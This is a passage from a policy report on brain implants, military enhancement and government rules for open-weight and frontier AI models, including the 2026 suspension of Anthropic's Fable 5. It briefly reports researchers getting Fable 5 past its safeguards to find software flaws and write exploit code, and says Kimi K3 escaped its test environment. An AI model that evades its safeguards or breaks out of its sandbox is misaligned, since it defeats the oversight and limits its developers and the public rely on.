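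Regulators have so far allowed brain implants mainly for people with serious illnesses or disabilities. A healthy buyer would need a company willing to sell, a surgeon willing to operate, and a regulator willing to accept the risk of brain surgery without a medical benefit. Companies can already prepare to sell to healthy people, because they learn how to interpret brain activity from each patient they treat.

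### Soldiers

Armies want to enhance healthy adults, which civilian medicine usually avoids. In 2018 the Pentagon's DARPA started its Next-Generation Nonsurgical Neurotechnology (N3) programme. It funded six teams to build brain-computer interfaces for able-bodied soldiers that would read and stimulate several parts of the brain at once. Some teams used only external devices, while others planned to put tiny particles or new genes into the brain without opening the skull. DARPA suggested that soldiers could use the interfaces to control groups of drones or defend computer networks when a conflict moves too fast for them to use a keyboard.

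In a 2020 opinion on "augmented soldiers", a French military ethics committee ruled out genetic changes and any enhancement that would weaken a soldier's free will or control over the use of force, or make it hard to return to civilian life. But it supported research into other methods, including implants, so that France would not fall behind countries with fewer scruples.

*Human Augmentation – The Dawn of a New Paradigm*, a study published by British and German defence planners in 2021, treated the soldier as a "platform" to improve, like a ship or an aircraft. It argued that national interest, rather than ethical argument, may in the end decide whether countries use augmentation, since those that refuse could lose influence and security to those that don't. The study was not government policy, but its reasoning resembles that of AI developers in a close race.

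Soldiers are less free than patients to refuse an enhancement such as an implant, because they answer to a commander. American pilots who took amphetamine "go pills" during the war in Afghanistan signed consent forms, but the forms warned that a commander could ground a pilot who refused the pills. During the Gulf War, the Food and Drug Administration let the military give troops certain experimental protective drugs without their consent. Congress later required the president to approve any waiver of consent for such drugs, but this protection is limited because the president also commands the military.

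An enhancement that a soldier can take off, such as an exoskeleton, causes less difficulty than an implant, because with an implant the army also has to say who will pay to maintain or remove it after the soldier leaves the service.

If an army classifies an enhancement, outside doctors can't check its safety and veterans may struggle to prove what caused an illness. After the Gulf War, researchers found it hard to establish who had taken which drugs because medical records were poor, though not deliberately secret. In 2021 the US Commerce Department restricted exports to China's Academy of Military Medical Sciences, partly over "purported brain-control weaponry", and gave the public almost no details. Such a claim about a rival gives a country a reason to start its own secret programme.

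Since these studies, private companies have made the most visible progress. Neuralink had no human patients when the British and German planners published their study. The four years planned for N3 have passed, and no army is publicly known to issue the kind of headset it described. NATO's 2024 strategy on biotechnology and human enhancement includes principles for responsible use but leaves its members to apply them.

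### What openness can mean in enhancement

Sharing knowledge about human enhancement has less effect than sharing AI model weights, but it still influences who can check a product and who can compete with its maker.

UK Biobank holds genetic and health data from half a million British volunteers and lets approved researchers, including those at companies, use it. Nucleus, an American company, used data from about 40,000 siblings of European ancestry in this collection to test its intelligence score, part of a service that Britain forbids its own clinics to offer. Sharing data doesn't spread its benefits equally, because genetic scores usually work much less well for people whose ancestry differs from that of the people studied.

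In October 2025 the company Nucleus Genomics released nine open-weight models for predicting health and longevity from an embryo's DNA, with the slogan "The future of genetics must be open". Researchers can test the models without asking the company, but a couple would still need a fertility clinic to use them.

The New York company OpenBCI publishes designs for equipment that reads brain signals through the scalp. A student can build or modify it, but the signals it picks up are much weaker than those an implant records. For implants, the most useful information to publish would be what another company needs to maintain them. This information would have helped Second Sight's patients even if nobody had been able to build a new device from it.

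Patent owners can let everyone use an invention or forbid certain uses. The Broad Institute, which owns important gene-editing patents, has barred its licensees from using them to modify human embryos. Such a condition is easier to enforce than the terms on an open-weight model, because an embryo clinic has staff, premises and customers that a court can find. But it binds only those who need the patent, and only until the patent expires.

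A government can pay for research and publish the results, or pay for access, as Hughes proposed. The United States has about 3.6 million births a year. If each followed one $20,000 IVF cycle and $10,000 of screening, this would cost $108 billion a year, or about 2% of national health spending. A rich country could afford that, but the expense would be hard to justify for an uncertain gain of a few IQ points, and most couples would not want IVF unless they needed it. Hughes's proposal would make much more sense for a cheap pill that worked.

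### UNESCO's rules for neurotechnology

In November 2025 the member states of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted a Recommendation on devices that read or influence the nervous system. Like other UNESCO recommendations, it guides national laws but does not bind governments. UNESCO's British, Canadian and German commissions summarised its main provisions in January 2026.

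UNESCO asks governments to make reliable neurotechnology available worldwide regardless of income or location, giving priority to health and the common good. It also asks them to ensure that their laws on enhancement do not increase inequality, lead to discrimination or compromise human dignity, and says that healthy children should not use neurotechnology merely to improve their performance. These aims are reasonable, but the summary mentions no fund to pay for access and no body like Buchanan's Institute that could pressure a company.

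The summary's only statement on military matters is that the Recommendation promotes peaceful use. Its rules for employers are much more specific. Workers must opt in freely and be able to opt out at any time, and employers may not use brain data for purposes the workers haven't agreed to. The summary does not say that armies must follow these rules. If they had to, a pilot could switch off a brain interface without fear of being taken off the mission.

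### Musk's case for brain implants

Musk thinks brain implants could protect people from AI that only a few control, as he explained in interviews for Tim Urban's 2017 essay *Neuralink and the Brain's Magical Future*. He argued that people already use phones and computers as extensions of their minds, but they enter information slowly, often with two thumbs. A fast link to the brain would make AI feel like part of the person using it. If billions of people had such links, AI would serve many people's separate aims, and no small group could use it to rule everyone else. Musk had helped found OpenAI on much the same idea.

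A faster link may not help healthy people much. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister, two researchers at Caltech, estimate that people think and act at only about 10 bits per second, whether they are typing, speaking or playing a video game, and predict that an implant would not let a healthy person communicate much faster. By Neuralink's own measure, Arbaugh reached about 8 bits per second when he moved a cursor, which is remarkable for a man who can't use his hands but no better than an ordinary mouse. Future implants might get around this limit by sending information into the brain, though nobody has shown that an implant can make a healthy person more intelligent.

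Even a perfect brain implant would not change who owns the AI it connects to. A company that can withdraw a closed model from its customers could also withdraw it from customers who had brain surgery to use it. Implants would also raise Hibbard's worry about intelligence depending on income.

The implant's maker would control its software, its repairs and perhaps the data it collects. Musk runs Neuralink and controls the AI developer xAI. OpenAI has invested in Merge Labs, a brain-interface company that Sam Altman co-founded. The people supplying the protection would therefore be among the few Musk says people need protection from. A dishonest supplier could favour its own AI model, charge more once removing the device had become dangerous, or study what customers focus on.

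Implants would serve Musk's purpose better if users could connect them to any model and several independent companies could repair them and update their software. A user could then choose an open-weight model that nobody can withdraw. But they would need about 24 AI chips to run one as large as Kimi K3 privately.

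## What governments have decided about open models

As of early December 2026, developers in the United States, the European Union, China and Britain can still publish model weights. The governments differ mainly in what they require developers to do before publishing. The toughest known action against a frontier model targeted a closed one, Anthropic's Fable 5.

### American policy up to 2025

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI led the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, to study whether the government should restrict powerful open-weight models. In July 2024 NTIA advised against restrictions for now. It had too little evidence to conclude either that restrictions were necessary or that they never would be. It recommended that the government keep collecting evidence on the marginal risk of open models and be ready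 to impose limits if the risk grew.

In January 2025 the Commerce Department published an export rule for AI chips and the weights of some advanced closed models. According to *The Open-Weight Paradox*, the rule excluded models whose weights were public. A company might therefore have needed a licence to send secret weights to a customer abroad, but not to publish the same weights online. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May, shortly before it would have taken effect. According to ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets*, the Commerce Department said the rule would have stifled innovation and burdened companies.

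Trump had already cancelled Biden's order. His AI Action Plan of July 2025 went further than NTIA and encouraged open models. According to the plan, open models let startups avoid depending on one supplier, let businesses and agencies keep sensitive data to themselves, and were needed for academic research. The administration also hoped that American open models would become the world's standard. The plan left each developer to decide whether to publish its models.

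### Executive Order 14409

Trump responded to Anthropic's Mythos Preview on 2 June 2026 with Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Its stated policy is to protect American computer systems without "overly burdensome regulation". The arrangement for new models works like this:

1. The government develops classified tests of how well models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
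2. A developer can ask whether a model it is building will count.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
4. The government and the developer together choose partners for early access, so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

Every step is voluntary for the developer, and the order forbids using these provisions to require a licence to develop or publish a model. Only hacking ability counts towards the threshold, so a model that could help someone make a biological virus but was poor at hacking would not be covered.

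The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the scheme will have gaps if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow or the review is too short. Collecting sensitive details about many companies' models in federal systems could also attract spies and criminals.

### Who suspended Fable 5

Ten days after Trump signed the order, his Commerce Department took a much less voluntary approach. On Friday 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Dario Amodei a letter requiring Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. This included foreigners in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 p.m., according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic could not check users' nationality,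 so it switched both models off for everyone.

The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), calls this the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two legal grounds in the letter:

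- **Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018** allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.
- **Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations** lets the department tell a company that it needs a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

Lutnick cited that risk, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. But a report by Amazon researchers prompted the letter. They had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite its safeguards, and in one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

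Lawyers and politicians questioned whether the law allowed this. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog asks whether Anthropic had exported anything, since the weights stayed on its own computers. In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), members of Congress asked Lutnick whether his department had followed the consultation and public notice procedure for controlling an emerging technology. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that no other agencies had reviewed the decision and that no such review was required.

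Anthropic objected to the standard as well as the procedure. It argued that any model's safeguards have narrow weaknesses, so no frontier company could release a new model if the government treated every such weakness as grounds for a recall. It later tested other models on the flaws described in Amazon's report. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several less capable models found the same flaws, and all eight models it tried, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic ran these tests in its own defence, but they suggest that the order withheld little from a foreign spy, who could use Kimi instead.

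### Why Fable 5 returned

On 26 June the government let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes Lutnick's letter, in which he reserved the right to change the list of approved users "at any time".

Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests to Fable 5. Anthropic says the classifier stops the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but also blocks more harmless programming requests than before. Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the shutdown. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), the company had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on procedures for these and future models, and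 report malicious activity. Lutnick can bring the controls back if Anthropic breaks these commitments or circumstances change.

The remedy doesn't fit the stated legal reason very well. A better classifier reduces what a foreign intelligence service could get out of Fable 5, but it doesn't keep the service from using the model, and foreigners around the world regained access on 1 July. The government seems to have used an export law to deal with a safety problem because it had no law meant for one. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in legislation.

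Some European lawmakers called the American power to cut off access a "kill switch" and a reason for Europe to build its own AI. If Anthropic had published the model's weights, foreign customers could have kept using it despite the order, but Anthropic could not then have added the new classifier to their copies.

### From voluntary review to permission

While Fable 5 was offline, the White House asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. OpenAI complied, but said this kind of government access process shouldn't become the long-term default (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). It released the model to a small group of partners on 26 June, and the administration approved a general release about two weeks later.

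The administration finished the framework for Executive Order 14409 in early August but kept it secret. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three unnamed people who said that the framework would focus on the best American products and would not apply to open-weight or open-source models. The report doesn't limit this exemption to American developers. In October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that the public still did not know which models the framework covers.

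Critics say the result amounts to licensing. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the June order against Anthropic works as a threat to every other developer, so a White House request is hard to refuse. The liberal think tank accepts that a government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, but objects that the president can decide in secret who gets early access. It gives the example of a White House approving the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner and rejecting the Democratic National Committee. It also cites the administration's dispute with Anthropic over military use as a reason for suspicion.

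For closed models, the charge is largely right. A developer may legally decline the review, but Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, which is how an official talks about a licence. Unlike a licensing system, the review has no rules that a company could read in advance or rely on in court.

*Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) suggests a reasonable compromise in which the government could publish the level of hacking ability that triggers a review without revealing the tests. For decades it has published the technical thresholds at which encryption and computer hardware fall under export controls, while keeping its assessment methods classified.

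The objection about licensing is weaker for open models if the reported exemption is real. But the exemption is misplaced, because the government can ask a company to repair or withdraw a closed model, as it did in June, while an open model has to be tested before publication. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues for including open models, partly because researchers say Kimi K3 escaped from its test environment, though it did not break into anyone else's systems.

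One argument against reviewing open models is that Chinese developers would be unlikely to submit theirs to the NSA, so a review would in practice slow only American open models, which already trail the Chinese ones. That is a fair reason to exempt a model weaker than those people can already download, but it wouldn't justify exempting an American open model that was clearly better at hacking than any other.

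### What export controls can reach

Once a model's weights are public, its developer no longer controls them, so a government can't control them by regulating the developer. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints, the most obvious of which is chips.

American chip policy has been inconsistent. In December 2025 the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 75,000 for Alibaba, which develops the open-weight Qwen models. If Alibaba's chips were as fast as H100s, they could train about 23 models the size of DeepSeek's V4-Pro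 at once, each in three months. None of the approved chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments to China. On 16 November the Commerce Department moved to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips in data centres abroad.

The First Amendment may limit the US government's power to stop an American developer from publishing a model's weights. A federal appeals court ruled in 2000 that the amendment's protection of free speech covers source code, which people write and read. Nobody can read weights in the same way. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech. Either way, Vagle would build free-speech protections into any licensing system, which could include clear standards, quick decisions and a right to go to court.

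Congress would probably have to create such a system. In 2024 the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws, and it expects agencies to have clear authority from Congress for decisions of great economic importance. Thorlin (2026) concludes in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that the Court's rulings leave the federal government a narrow path to regulating open-weight models.

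### Chinese models in the United States

American export controls don't stop an American company from downloading a model made in China. As of November, the Trump administration had discussed other ways to discourage this but had not restricted or punished Chinese AI companies over their models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*.

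In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House's technology policy director, accused China of stealing American AI companies' intellectual property on an "industrial scale". In July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government could sanction Chinese companies found to have done this through distillation. Sanctions would hurt a developer that sells access to its models or needs American suppliers. They would have less effect on weights already in use, because they mainly cut off payments and contracts. Airbnb and DoorDash neither pay nor have contracts with the developers of the Chinese models they use, though their lawyers might still advise them to switch.

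The Treasury and Kratsios's office have also discussed requiring American companies that use Chinese models to say so on their websites. Three unnamed people told Reuters this was a way to discourage reliance on the models without new restrictions that could anger industry or Beijing. It isn't clear whether the idea has much support, and the government has issued no rule. Such a rule would have told Cursor's customers what Composer 2 was built on. It could also embarrass the government, which reportedly used an Alibaba model on a website for searching proposed federal regulations, even though the FBI had accused Alibaba of copying Anthropic's technology.

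The chairmen of two House committees have also investigated how American companies use Chinese models. A ban would go further than disclosure, but it would deprive American companies of cheap models that everyone else could still use.

### Proposals for the new Congress

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. The new Congress does not meet until January 2027, so it has not formally proposed anything. The ideas below come from current members and outside groups, and none was law in early December.

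- **FRONTIER Act.** Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, is rewriting this bill and may go ahead without her Republican co-author. Her version would expand the reporting of safety incidents and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. It would override only those state AI laws that are less strict.
- **AI OVERWATCH Act.** According to Lau and colleagues, a revised version would stop China for good from buying top AI chips or using them remotely. Supporters want to add chip restrictions to the annual defence bill before the present Congress ends.
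- **Power to halt a release.** Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants the government to be able to stop the deployment of models that pose a catastrophic risk. It also wants mandatory incident reports and rules on liability.
- **Limits on that power.** The Center for American Progress would allow temporary restrictions on a model, open or closed, but require disclosure and access to the courts. It also suggests that Congress might be able to overrule the president.

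A government with the power to halt deployment could stop an open model only before publication, when the evidence of harm is usually weakest. A law meant to cover both open and closed models would therefore need to require tests before release.

Trahan's clause on state laws also matters for open models. California's 2025 law on frontier AI applies to developers that use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model, and has no exemption for those that publish the weights. The largest developers must publish a safety plan, and the state's attorney general can seek fines of up to $1 million. A weaker federal law that overrode California's would leave American developers of open models with fewer obligations than they have now.

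### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has applied to developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. It exempts developers of open-source models from some duties because European lawmakers thought such models helped research and innovation and were already fairly transparent. These developers must still meet the duties on copyright and training data, since publishing a model's weights reveals little about either.

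| Duty | Closed model | Open-source model | Open-source model with "systemic risk" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documents for regulators | Yes | No | Yes |
| Give information to companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a policy for respecting copyright | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
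| Test for serious risks, reduce them, report incidents and keep the model secure | Only with systemic risk | No | Yes |

The exemption ends when a model poses systemic risk, which the law presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. Developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the threshold or of learning that it will. Early notice from open developers is sensible because, according to the law's preamble, compliance may be harder to ensure after a model is published.

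The larger Apertus model, at about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, is below the threshold, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, at almost 10²⁵, is just below it. Because the threshold is based on computing rather than ability, a university model well behind the frontier would, on the presumption alone, get the same treatment as one of the strongest open models in the world.

A model with published weights qualifies for the exemption only if its licence lets people use, change and redistribute it freely. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a developer loses the exemption if it limits use to research, charges for the model, or makes companies above a certain size obtain a separate licence. The new Chinese licences that require large commercial users to negotiate would probably fail this test.

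Most people who adapt an open model take on none of the original developer's duties. The guidelines treat them as the developer of a new model only if the adaptation takes more than a third of the computing used for the original. Someone could remove the safeguards with a tiny fraction of that computing.

A voluntary code of practice explains how developers can comply. According to Özcan and colleagues, the code emphasises safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to companies that build on the model, because open models are hard to monitor after release. Mistral reportedly committed to the code, while Meta refused, saying it went beyond the law.

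In August 2026, the Commission gained the power to fine these developers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. It can also order a model off the European market. That would stop a company from selling an open model in Europe, but people would keep the copies they already had. A foreign developer with no European business might not pay a fine.

### China and Britain

China's leaders have supported open release for years. The national five-year plan adopted in 2021 backed open-source communities. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang told an international AI conference in Shanghai that China would share its technology and promote open-source development. The next month, an official plan for spreading AI through the economy also called for more open-source work. The stated aims were faster innovation and wider access to AI, including in poorer countries.

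China's main rules on generative AI date from 2023 and apply to any company that offers a service to the public in China, whether its model is open or closed. Özcan and colleagues describe them as mostly concerned with controlling content and protecting intellectual property and users' rights, and less with the dangers of advanced AI. The rules do not cover research that a company keeps from the Chinese public. A developer that uploads weights for foreigners therefore faces fewer legal demands than one that launches a chatbot in Beijing, where officials can require a security assessment.

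Official but non-binding Chinese guidance on AI safety, revised in September 2025, warned that faults in an open model can spread to products built on it and that criminals can misuse such models. Beijing has also reportedly considered, but not adopted, limits on foreign access to its most advanced models. Such limits would reverse its policy of sharing.

Britain tests models through AISI, which has no legal power to stop a release. Özcan and colleagues expected an AI bill in 2025, but a government update in September 2026 still listed no bill for frontier models. Britain and the United States declined to sign the declaration of the February 2025 Paris summit, whose signatories endorsed open-source AI without distinguishing advanced models from others.

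| Jurisdiction | What triggers a duty | Are open weights exempt? | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, model review | Nothing, because the review is voluntary | Reportedly yes | Nobody formally, though the Commerce Department can threaten export controls |
| United States, export controls | A rule, or a letter to a particular company | Published weights are generally out of reach | Commerce Department |
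| California | Training with more than 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties for the largest companies | No | State attorney general |
| European Union | Putting a general-purpose model on the market, with extra duties for systemic risk | From some duties, until the model poses systemic risk | European Commission, through its AI Office |
| China | Offering a generative AI service to the public in China | No, but publishing weights is not in itself such a service | Cyberspace Administration and other ministries |
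| Britain | No law specific to frontier models | Not applicable | Nobody; AISI tests models but cannot block them |
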